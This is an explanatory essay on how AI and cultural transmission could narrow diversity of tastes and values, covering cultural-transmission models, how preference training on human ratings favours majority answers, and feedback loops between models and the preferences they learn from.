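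National music charts also diverged for part of this period. On Spotify's top-200 lists in 39 countries, the number of different songs rose from 2017 until about the end of 2019, and songs that charted in many countries at once became rarer. Charts that were already similar became more alike and less like those in other groups of countries, much as neighbouring countries did in the values surveys.

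The pattern isn't universal. *The Sound of Diversity* (Cuntz, Muscarnera and Sahli, 2025) examined iTunes charts in 17 countries from 2013 to 2022. The local share of consumption rose in Japan, Italy, Germany and South Africa but fell in the United Kingdom, Brazil, Spain, Belgium, Australia and Mexico.

A local artist may also make music in an international style. Jeong (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Cultural Style Diffusion Through Era Classification*, used a model that estimates from a song's sound which era of the American charts it resembles. For Korean chart songs, the gap between the estimated era and the real one halved in the 1990s and stayed at that level. Korean listeners could therefore choose Korean singers while those singers' music moved closer to American music in style.

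National tastes are still somewhat connected to broader culture. *Do Music Preferences Reflect Cultural Values?* (2025) grouped 62 countries by the sound and content of their popular music, and the groups partly matched the cultural zones of the World Values Survey. But countries in the same zone often share a language and a border, which could explain the match even if music and values are unrelated.

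### How a minority view survives

Children learn values from their families as well as from everyone else. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) showed how this can keep a population mixed. In its model, every child has one parent, who holds either trait $a$ or trait $b$, such as being devout or secular. A parent with trait $a$ passes it on directly with probability $d_a$, and a parent with trait $b$ with probability $d_b$. If the parent doesn't pass the trait on directly, the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole population.

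If $q$ is the share of people with trait $a$, then from one generation to the next it changes by

$$\Delta q=q(1-q)(d_a-d_b)$$

The trait whose parents succeed more often gains ground. If the probabilities never changed, it would eventually take over.

Bisin and Verdier assume that parents want their children to be happy but judge their children's lives by their own values, which the economists call imperfect empathy. A secular mother may love her devout son and still think he has chosen worse. Parents therefore put effort into passing on their own trait, and they put in more when society is unlikely to do it for them. With a simple cost of effort, which Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, use throughout their survey of later work, the probabilities are

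$$d_a=(1-q)I_a, \qquad d_b=q\,I_b$$

where $I_a$ is how much an $a$ parent minds having a $b$ child, and $I_b$ is the reverse. The two probabilities are equal when

$$q^*=\frac{I_a}{I_a+I_b}$$

Suppose $I_a$ is 0.6 and $I_b$ is 0.4, which makes the stable share 60 per cent.

| Share with trait *a* now | *a* parents who succeed | *b* parents who succeed | Share with trait *a* in the next generation |
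|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 4% | 14.5% |
| 60% | 24% | 24% | 60% |
| 90% | 6% | 36% | 87.3% |

When a trait is rarer than its stable share, parents who hold it try harder to pass it on, so it becomes more common. This helps explain why minorities last. Models that leave out this extra effort predict that the smallest minorities will assimilate fastest. *Cultural Transmission* (2020) notes that this prediction contradicts the resilience researchers have observed.

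At 60 per cent, parents on both sides work to influence their children, but the population doesn't change, and it wouldn't change if they all stopped. Bisin and Verdier conclude that parents put too much effort into this contest.

### When the mixture breaks down

A minority can lose its protection if parents try harder to pass on their trait when it is common. Religious parents, for example, may find it easier to raise devout children when a congregation and a faith school are nearby. As the congregation shrinks, they may give up, which speeds the decline.

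Values may also blend. In the basic model, a child is either wholly devout or wholly secular, but children often end up somewhere in between. If everyone's position is 80 per cent their parent's and 20 per cent the national average, differences from the average shrink by a fifth each generation, to about a third of their original size after five generations.

Parents may misjudge how common their values are. In *Cultural Transmission with Incomplete Information*, Della Lena and Panebianco (2019) found that when this happens, parents' effort to pass on their values can rise with their group's true size, which removes the protection for small groups. A personalised feed could cause this mistake by showing a minority family mostly people who agree with them, so the parents see no need to teach what everyone seems to believe.

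The population can also stay mixed but lose its centrists. Wu and Zhang (2022) added centrists to a model with a left and a right extreme. In this model, if parents at each extreme mind having a child at the opposite extreme at least twice as much as having a centrist child, they work so hard to pass on their views that the centrists die out.

### Putting television in the model

Hauk and Immordino (2011), in *Parents, Television and Cultural Change*, replaced the randomly picked adult with a television. Parents divide their free time between teaching their child and watching television, which is entertaining but may pass on the wrong trait. If $c$ is the share of coverage that favours the family's trait, a parent succeeds in teaching with probability

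$$t=\frac{I(1-c)-E}{k}$$

or not at all if this is negative. $I$ is how much the parent minds a change of trait, $E$ is the entertainment value of television and $k$ is the cost of teaching.

A single broadcaster funded by advertising gives both traits some coverage because it wants both audiences. Both traits survive if television is entertaining enough. When channels compete, each specialises in one trait, since families watch the channel that suits them best. If the majority is large enough, however, every channel serves it and the minority trait eventually dies out.

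If $I$ is 1, $E$ is 0.4 and $k$ is 1, then with two channels the minority loses all coverage once the majority exceeds about 62 per cent of the population. The threshold rises to 72 per cent with three channels and, by the same reasoning, to 91 per cent with ten, because a channel gains more from the whole minority audience than from a tenth of the majority. Two channels are therefore the worst case, and a market with many low-cost producers would be much safer for the minority. Subscriptions also help, because a channel can charge minority viewers for programmes they can't get elsewhere.

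Hauk and Immordino conclude that politicians' fears of cultural extinction are exaggerated, but their model assumes that parents know exactly what television teaches and adjust to it. Some real parents do this. Granzberg and colleagues (1977) found that the most traditional Cree families in Canada refused to own a television, and some felt they had to destroy one they had just bought. Many other parents probably have only a rough idea of what their children watch.

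### When imports erode a culture and when they provoke a defence

Large countries have an advantage in trading films and programmes because most of the cost comes before the first viewing. If a film can earn $1 per resident at home, a producer in a country of 300 million can spend 60 times as much as one in a country of five million, then sell it abroad at a low price. Local producers survive if audiences value familiar places, jokes and language enough to accept smaller budgets. The Spotify data suggest that many audiences do, at least in music, even when imports cost them nothing extra.

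Whether parents resist imported values depends on how much they care. In the same television model, with $E$ at 0.4 and $k$ at 1, if imports reduce local coverage from 80 to 50 per cent, parents with an $I$ of 0.5 still do no teaching, while parents with an $I$ of 1 start teaching and succeed 10 per cent of the time. Their child's chance of keeping the local trait still falls from 80 to 55 per cent, but without teaching it would fall to 50 per cent.

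In this example, imports erode the local culture even though they provoke a defence. The defence would work better if the imports were less entertaining or teaching were easier. The model also suggests that tastes will converge more readily than values, since most parents mind much less when their child's taste in music changes than when their child's religion does.

Artists can defend a local culture by adapting imported styles. Cuntz and colleagues mention hip-hop in German, French and Italian, which has kept loyal audiences at home. Governments can also set quotas. Canada requires at least 35 per cent of the popular music on radio to be Canadian, and French stations must play at least 40 per cent of their songs in French, according to *‘Glocalisation’ of Music Streaming within and across Europe*. But quotas based on nationality or language offer little protection if AI makes music more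 alike. A French station could meet the language rule with songs from an American model that writes fluent French.

### Competition between groups

Groups might keep their variety if it made them more successful. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tests this by simulating people learning a skill. In the simulation, "complement" users take suggestions from AI but do most of the work themselves, while "substitute" users let AI do most of it.

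In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. A typical learner falls short by $\alpha$, but results vary by an amount $\beta$, so a few learners may surpass their model. AI reduces both numbers. Among $N$ learners, the best one beats the old master on average by

$$\beta(\ln N+0.577)-\alpha$$

Suppose $N$ is 1,000, $\alpha$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 1 without AI. In one comparison, Zhong and colleagues assumed that complement use reduces $\alpha$ by 20 per cent and $\beta$ by 5 per cent, while substitute use halves both. These assumptions give the following results, relative to the person everyone is copying:

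| AI use | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +3.5 |
| Complement | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| Substitute | −1.7 | +1.7 |

The average person does best by letting AI do the work, but the group then improves more slowly because the next generation has a less skilled master to copy. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, the group that used AI to complement its own work overtook the group that used AI as a substitute after 18 generations.

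Substitute use took over when people could copy anyone's way of using AI. But when they mostly copied members of their own group, groups of complement users had time to pull ahead, and others then adopted their approach. In one run with three groups, this happened when 85 per cent of contacts were within the group. In a wider set of runs with other settings, more than 90 per cent of contacts had to be within the group.

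The researchers acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. The model also concerns skills, where everyone agrees who is best. Values have no such agreed ranking, so a group with a wide range of moral views wouldn't necessarily outcompete a uniform one. The result therefore applies better to songwriting technique than to beliefs about family. It depends on groups staying fairly separate, which shared AI could make harder.

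### One model as tutor, companion and storyteller

Today a child often picks up different values from parents, teachers, friends and favourite programmes. If the same few AI models helped with homework, responded to the child's worries and made up the bedtime story, those influences could all favour the same values. Parents who used the models to plan what they teach at home would reinforce those values.

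The Bisin and Verdier model gives a rough idea of how much influence this would take. Suppose AI settles the matter for a share $h$ of children and always steers them to trait $a$, while all other families behave as before. Trait $a$ then changes by

$$\Delta q=(1-h)\,q(1-q)(d_a-d_b)+h(1-q)$$

With the earlier numbers, the stable share of trait $a$ rises from 60 per cent without AI to 75 per cent if $h$ is 0.1 and to 88 per cent if it is 0.2. If $h$ is above about 0.29, trait $b$ dies out, even though parents with that trait try hardest to pass it on when few of them are left. If AI instead passed on each trait as often as society does, the stable share would remain 60 per cent, so the danger in this model comes from AI consistently favouring one trait.

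Parents would also struggle to notice that lean. They can read a textbook or watch an episode, but few will read years of their child's conversations with a companion. A storyteller fluent in every language would also weaken the protection that language gives local culture. If schools in different countries used the same tutor, their pupils would in effect have more contact with one another's culture. Substitute use spread under that condition in the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, who recommend keeping organisations separate and training several specialised models on different data.

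Wealth and religion would probably be less affected. Countries that are similar in both tend to share values, and people experience both directly, not only through stories. A farmer who depends on his sons in old age has reasons to value obedience that a chatbot can't easily remove.

AI could also strengthen minorities. A television channel can't suit every family, but a chatbot can talk differently to each one. A Welsh-speaking or Orthodox Jewish family could ask for a tutor that teaches in their language or from their tradition, which would make it easier to pass on. In the television model, parents teach more when teaching is easier. The benefit depends on how faithfully the tutor represents their tradition, and on whether the company behind it lets families change its values as well as how it speaks.

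## How training on human preferences favours majority tastes

An AI tutor or storyteller can serve a minority only if, after training, it can still give answers that most people wouldn't choose. Training on human preferences makes such answers less likely. When 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer, the trained model can end up giving it 98 per cent of the time. Models also lose variety for other reasons, and in the recent case that researchers have traced most closely, most of the loss came before preference training began.

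### From people's choices to a model's answers

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the usual process. It starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers:

1. Developers show people a prompt with two of the model's answers and ask which they prefer.
2. They fit the reward model so that its scores predict these choices.
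3. They adjust the main model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Only the gap between the rewards matters. If 60 per cent of people prefer A, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41.

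In the third step, the penalty is a number $\beta$ multiplied by a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. The best the model can then do is to give answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the answer's probability at the start. A low $\beta$ makes the penalty weak and lets small differences in reward have large effects. With the 60/40 split, the formula gives these results:

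| Chance of A at the start | Chance of A with β = 1 | With β = 0.5 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, a $\beta$ of 1 reproduces the split among raters. A $\beta$ of 0.1 makes the reward gap count ten times as much, which raises the odds of A from 1.5 to 1 to about 58 to 1. With no penalty, the model would always give A, even if only 51 per cent of people preferred it. Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when minority preferences virtually disappear.

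The bottom row shows that the model doesn't always favour the answer most raters prefer. With a $\beta$ of 1, it still mostly gives B, because B was much more common at the start. Training can therefore favour what was common in the earlier training data as well as what most raters like. The bias towards earlier data may be large in practice, because the starting model in Xiao and colleagues' experiments often gave one of two answers nearly all the probability.

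*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular shortcut that trains the main model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It is designed to reach the same solution, so the same arithmetic applies. Developers can stop training before the model reaches that solution, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

### What a single reward model hides

A 60/40 split between answers A and B can mean that everyone finds them about equally good and picks A slightly more often, or that 60 per cent of people love A and hate B while the other 40 per cent feel the reverse. The comparison data look the same in both cases, so a single reward model gives the same scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared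 judgement. A minority's view can therefore be lost even if every rater is careful and sincere.

When there are more than two answers, the answer with the highest reward may be one that few people like best. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the rewards rank answers by Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a random alternative.

Suppose 100 readers compare a horror story, a romance and a mild mystery. Forty-five rank them horror, mystery, romance, and 45 rank them romance, mystery, horror. The other ten like the mystery best and split evenly over the other two. The mystery beats each rival by 55 to 45, so it gets the highest reward. A model that started out equally likely to write each story would, after training with a $\beta$ of 0.1, write the mystery 79 per cent of the time, although only a tenth of readers like it best. Preference training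 can therefore favour a compromise that most people find acceptable over stories that many people love. Halpern and colleagues note that critics have long complained that Borda's rule rewards blandness.

Developers sometimes ask several people about each pair and keep only the most common choice, which makes the majority look larger than it is. If 60 per cent of the population prefers option A and five people rate each pair, the recorded choice would be A 68 per cent of the time. With very many raters, it would nearly always be A.

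Some disagreement is noise, however. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer only 68 per cent of the time. This rate would be expected if each person had a stable favourite in every pair but picked it only 80 per cent of the time. With that much noise, a recorded 60/40 split would come from a real split of about 67/33. Averaging over many ratings helps remove such errors, but it also removes lasting differences in taste.

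### Whose opinions score highly

Reward models' scores match the opinions of some groups more closely than those of others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven openly available reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, then compared them with the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income and religion.

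How closely the reward models matched a group's opinions depended mainly on the model, but the models largely matched the same groups best. The correlation between their rankings of the groups averaged 0.67 and reached 0.91 for income groups. They matched people from the American South with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less closely. Prompting the reward models to favour a particular group's opinions didn't overcome the bias.

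This result doesn't fit the common description of AI as reflecting educated, high-income liberals, which researchers give in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*. Both may be true, since the Dornsife researchers were comparing cultures worldwide and discussing finished chatbots, which also learn from other data. Elle's method may also explain part of the result, because a reward model that scored every answer about equally would look closest to whichever group was most divided, even if it favoured nobody's opinion.

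### Raters prefer familiar writing

Preference training can narrow a model's output even if all raters have the same tastes. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed 6,874 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt, and people had rated them equally correct. The researchers measured each answer's typicality by the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gave it. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality was clearly above zero with both base models used (0.57 and 0.65).

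If raters give typicality a weight of $\alpha$, then among equally good answers the trained model's probabilities become

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, which corresponds to the temperature of 0.5 in the earlier example about metaphors for time.

Zhang and colleagues call the preference for familiar writing a bias, but part of it may be reasonable. Familiar writing is often easier to follow, which makes an answer more helpful even if it is no more correct. People may want more surprise from a novel than from an answer to a practical question, so they could give familiarity less weight when judging fiction.

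### How much variety training removes

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of small open models, where one model in each pair had received an additional round of preference training. The researchers simulated 150 people with each model and asked each simulated person twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. In a varied population, one person's two answers should be closer together than answers from different people.

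Real people scored 15.8 on this measure, higher than any of the models. Preference training was associated with a drop of 0.5, about 3 per cent of the human score, so most of the gap between models and people had another cause. In a second task, the simulated people answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The estimated chance that they held more than one concept of a word was about 8 percentage points lower after preference training. This was a larger loss relative to the human figures, which were 43 per cent for animals and 69 per cent for politicians.

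In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied when models lost variety by comparing versions of the Olmo 3 models that the developers had released from each stage of training. The researchers generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

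| Model | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Think model lost most of its variety while learning from the answers of just two other models. Preference training reduced variety more in the Instruct model, which had more of it when that training began. Some of the preferences came from AI judges, so the table is imperfect evidence about human raters.

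The effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Some of the lost variety was probably incoherent writing that few readers would miss. The Think model lost 78 per cent of its variety on prompts about contested topics, where people have good reason to want several views.

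The wording of the trained models' answers stayed varied, or became more so, even as their meanings converged. The answers may also have kept a wider range of views than the 78 per cent figure suggests. Karouzos and colleagues used another model to check pairs of answers for contradictions. On contested topics, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, though the Instruct model's did not. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

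Alignment also doesn't give a model one fixed ranking of values. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared five families of models before and after alignment, which for most of them included preference training. The models chose what to do in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. They also gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the most important values. After alignment, a model's repeated answers generally ranked the values more similarly, so they did narrow in that respect. But that ranking still only weakly matched the values implied by the model's short choices.

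The base model can affect a model's values more than the preference data does. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares eight models, trained using every combination of two base models, two sets of preferences and two training methods. It tests how each model balances honesty against kindness, for example when commenting on someone's bad cake. The base model appeared to affect this balance more than the preferences or the training method did. Even with a representative group of raters, a company could therefore get a model whose values depend heavily on its earlier training.

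### Matching the split or the person

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a reward for spreading probability over many answers. The ideal solution then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so if raters split 60/40 between two answers, the model produces them in the same ratio.

Their first version badly damaged one small model's writing. The text's perplexity, which is usually low for fluent writing, was about 2,340, compared with about 7 after standard training. A second version, which applied the new reward only to plausible text, reduced two small models' mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 per cent.

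A model that matches the split in people's preferences can still satisfy fewer of them than one that always follows the majority. If 60 per cent of people prefer story A and 40 per cent prefer story B, a model that always gives A satisfies 60 per cent. A model that picks A at random 60 per cent of the time satisfies only 52 per cent, because it often gives A to people who prefer B and B to people who prefer A. The random model keeps both kinds of story in circulation, but fewer readers get the kind they prefer.

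A personalised reward model could in principle give everyone their preferred answer. But it has to learn each person's taste from far fewer comparisons than a shared model uses, and those comparisons are noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on strong preferences, because people were too inconsistent about the weak ones. As with recommendations, personalisation could also show people less that is new to them. On moral questions, it could mean telling people what they already think.

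### Representing several groups

A single model can also represent disagreement without learning about each user. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes three ways to do this: the model can present several reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as a chosen population does. Someone asking whether adult children should house their parents could get a summary of several traditions' views, or the view of one tradition they name. The summary takes longer to read, and requesting a particular view only helps people who know what to ask for.

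Developers can also limit how badly a model may treat any group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training methods that maximise people's total welfare while keeping harm to individuals or groups within a chosen bound. It illustrates them with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The methods assume that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of fixed features, which may suit kidney allocation better than fiction. Protecting one group can also lower everyone else's total welfare.

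Someone must still choose the groups and the limits. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that this makes alignment a matter of justified governance, because a majority's preferences can conflict with individual liberty or the protection of minorities. Even apparent agreement may be misleading. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that nearly everyone wanted AI to be truthful, but they disagreed about what makes something true.

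### Asking more people and offering them real choices

Broader groups of raters would make reward models less dependent on a few people's tastes. The French government's public website compar:IA, for example, collects preferences between chatbots' answers in French. But more raters don't remove every bias. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that people may favour an answer for its style or because it arrived faster. According to USC Dornsife, companies already employ raters in many countries but train them to apply standardised Western criteria, which loses much of the benefit of a broader group.

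Raters also need different answers to choose from. If both answers to a question about work urge people to follow their passion, someone who puts family duty first can't express that preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found this problem with Llama 3.3, whose answers overwhelmingly favoured self-expression and so skewed the recorded preferences the same way. It proposes generating sets of deliberately varied answers. This is probably among the easiest improvements to make, since it changes what raters see without requiring more of them. But if developers then average the recorded preferences into one reward, a minority can still lose every close comparison.

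### Rewarding variety

Several recent methods make variety part of the training goal. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours answers that are both good and rare, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. MoDA, from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), adds markers to the model's input that stand for different modes of answering, so one prompt can lead to several distinct answers. All such methods need a good measure of quality, or they will reward answers that are merely odd.

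Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for one answer at a time. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, so the probabilities may add little. Both methods produce more text for the same request, and most people who want a bedtime story will ask for only one.

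A model can also produce varied work that misrepresents readers' tastes. If a tenth of readers want tragic endings, a model that makes half its endings tragic is diverse but represents readers badly. Models have trouble producing such proportions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked instruction-tuned models to pick at random from equally likely options, and more than 94 per cent of calls gave the same option. The models could often state the correct proportions, however, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) proposes training models to follow the proportions they state.

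### Whether preferences are the right target

All these remedies rely on people's preferences, which some critics think are the wrong target. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that facts about what people choose can't settle what they ought to choose. He also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, a reward model that gives every answer a single score misrepresents values, however many people rate the answers.

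Ratings seem to contain little direct information about values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) used an AI classifier to sort the reasons raters gave for their choices, and only 11.4 per cent of the feedback mentioned agreement with the rater's values. That share did not rise steadily as the values expressed in the two answers diverged. People often chose the more helpful, accurate or better-written answer instead, so they could reward values they didn't share.

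Training on preferences is practical because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, people are much better at recognising a good answer than at writing down what makes it good. Few readers could specify what they want from a ghost story, but most can say which of two they liked. Written principles don't avoid the problem of disagreement either, because somebody has to choose them and decide what happens when they conflict. Spizzirri accepts that preference training is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. He mainly objects to fixing a set of values in advance for systems that act on their own and change the world around them.

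The objection is much stronger for values than for tastes. If a listener consistently prefers one song to another, that may be almost all there is to know about which song suits her. But she may prefer one answer about euthanasia because she agrees with it or just because she finds it clearer, and a developer would need to ask her why. Even then, her reasons would be limited evidence of her own values if AI had already helped to shape them.

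## How models and the preferences they learn from could narrow each other

Ratings become harder to interpret once AI has influenced the people who give them. A company might train a model on readers' ratings, sell them its stories for a few years, and then ask the same readers to rate the next model's stories. The feedback loop would run like this:

1. People read, watch and listen to a lot of AI-made work.
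2. Some come to like what they meet often, or lose interest in looking further.
3. Their new tastes show up in their ratings, and in the text and pictures they publish.
4. The company trains its next model on both, and that model produces more of what people now like.

The company would probably see this as success. Suppose 60 per cent of readers prefer happy endings, 40 per cent prefer tragic ones, and the model writes only happy ones. If a tenth of the remaining tragedy lovers change their minds each year, 76 per cent of readers will prefer happy endings after five years. Approval will have risen by 16 percentage points although the stories are no better, and the readers who changed their minds will be satisfied.

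Researchers have some evidence for each step of the loop, but nobody has followed the same people and models through the whole of it. Most of what is known comes from mathematical models, so it depends on their assumptions. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), users choose which outputs the next model learns from, while their preferences drift towards what the current model produces. If the model learns only from these outputs, a single item eventually dominates, even if users preferred it only slightly at first. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) found that variety survives when several different preferences guide the selection. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people's preferences continue to differ, and exposure to the same AI-made works could make those preferences more alike.

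### Settling for the default

The works that models learn from can become less varied even if nobody's taste changes. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) show how this could happen when people accept a generic output because explaining what they want takes effort.

In their model, each user has a preference $\theta$, such as how dark she likes a story to be. Preferences follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the AI starts with an accurate picture of that curve. The user's instructions convey her preference as a signal $s$, which is equal to $\theta$ plus random error with standard deviation $\sigma_U$. The AI then produces

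$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_U^2}\,s+\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_U^2}\,\mu$$

The vaguer the instructions, the larger $\sigma_U$ is and the closer the output comes to the average taste. The user chooses how precise to be by minimising

$$E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_U^2}\right)$$

The first term is the expected mismatch between what she wants and what she gets. The second is the effort of explaining, weighted by $\lambda$. She can also do the work herself and get exactly what she wants, with a fixed loss of $\Gamma$.

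If $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1 and $\Gamma$ is 1.2, the formulas give these results:

| Distance of the user's taste from the average | What she does | Average distance of the result from the average | Mismatch | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | Instructs the AI | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Instructs the AI | 1.57 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
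| 3 | Works alone | 3 | 0 | 1.20 |

About 61 per cent of users accept the default, and only 1.4 per cent work alone. The mismatch is largest for people whose tastes are about 0.87 from the average. The default suits them badly, but their tastes are not quite unusual enough to make explaining them worthwhile.

The company then trains the next AI on these outputs, so that AI learns a narrower range of tastes than people really have and gives unusual instructions less weight. For example, if the learned tastes still followed a bell curve but with half the variance, instructions that used to count for half of the output would count for only a third. Users would have to explain more to get the same result, and some would stop trying. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral". Unlike model collapse, it can happen without any errors in the AI.

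Whether the spiral ends with everyone getting the same output depends on the people with the most unusual tastes. If everyone must use the AI and there is a limit to how unusual tastes can be, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If there is no limit, some people always find it worthwhile to explain themselves to the AI, so outputs never become fully identical, though variety may still shrink towards zero. Castro and colleagues expect it to shrink this way when tastes follow a bell curve, but they haven't proved it. In their simulations, outputs also gathered around a few popular alternatives to the average.

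People's ability to work without AI prevents a complete collapse in variety. When the AI's output becomes too generic, the people with the most unusual tastes stop using it. Their own work then enters the training data and makes the output more varied, so they return and the cycle starts again.

Satisfaction is also a poor warning signal in the model. If everyone accepts the default and the company moves it 0.1 away from the average taste, everything people produce moves by 0.1, but the average mismatch rises only from 1 to 1.01. A survey of users would hardly detect the change.

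The model leaves out quality and the enjoyment of surprise, and it reduces taste to a single dimension. It also keeps tastes fixed, so it explains how the range of works could narrow but not how the range of tastes could. Castro and colleagues suggest that the spiral would get worse if AI outputs also changed what people wanted.

### Hearing one's own opinion back

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models lock-in, a state in which some beliefs dominate and alternatives can no longer easily recover. People's views do change in this model. An AI and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the height of a mountain. Each round, every person takes a new, imperfect measurement, tells the AI their current estimate and hears the AI's summary of everyone's estimates.

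Confidence here means precision, or one divided by the variance of an estimate. If $p_t$ lists the confidence that each participant's own measurements justify, and $q_t$ lists their total confidence after hearing from others, then

$$q_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+Wq_t$$

$W$ is the trust matrix. For an AI and three people, it is

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}0&\lambda_1&\lambda_1&\lambda_1\\ \lambda_2&0&0&0\\ \lambda_2&0&0&0\\ \lambda_2&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

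In the top row, $\lambda_1$ is how much the AI trusts each person. In the first column, $\lambda_2$ is how much each person trusts the AI. The remaining zeros mean that people don't listen to one another.

The problem comes from counting the same evidence twice. For example, someone tells an AI that a mountain is about 3,000 metres high, and the AI repeats this in a summary. The person takes the summary as independent support and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from that added confidence and passes it on to all its users.

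Each trip from the AI to the people and back multiplies this borrowed confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Lock-in happens when this product is greater than 1. With $N=101$ and both trust values, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, at 0.1, the product is $100\times0.1\times0.1=1$, which is exactly the threshold.

If both trust values are 0.09, the product is 0.81, and the AI eventually counts each measurement about $1/(1-0.81)=5.3$ times. People become overconfident, but new measurements still bring them to the right answer because all the evidence is inflated in the same way. When both values are 0.11, the product is 1.21. After ten round trips, the echo of an early measurement is almost seven times as strong, so new measurements can't outweigh it and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

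Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, since trust of just over 0.1 is enough with 100 people. But larger populations don't automatically cross the threshold. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the product would be $\lambda_2$, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person's view tends to fall as a group grows.

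### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. In each round, another copy of the model summarised all the agents' opinions and gave them the summary as expert advice, and the agents then revised their opinions.

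On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. On whether people should see the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and gathered around 0.9. An adviser that only averaged opinions would have left the group near the middle, so something else probably moved opinions toward 0.9, perhaps the language model's own bias.

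Agents built from language models can also converge without contact. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that such agents lost 44 per cent of the variance in their opinions over ten rounds even when they worked alone, almost all of it by the second round. Groups of agents lost 70 to 86 per cent, depending on the network that connected them. Contact therefore makes opinions more alike, but simulations exaggerate its effect if they don't compare groups with agents working alone.

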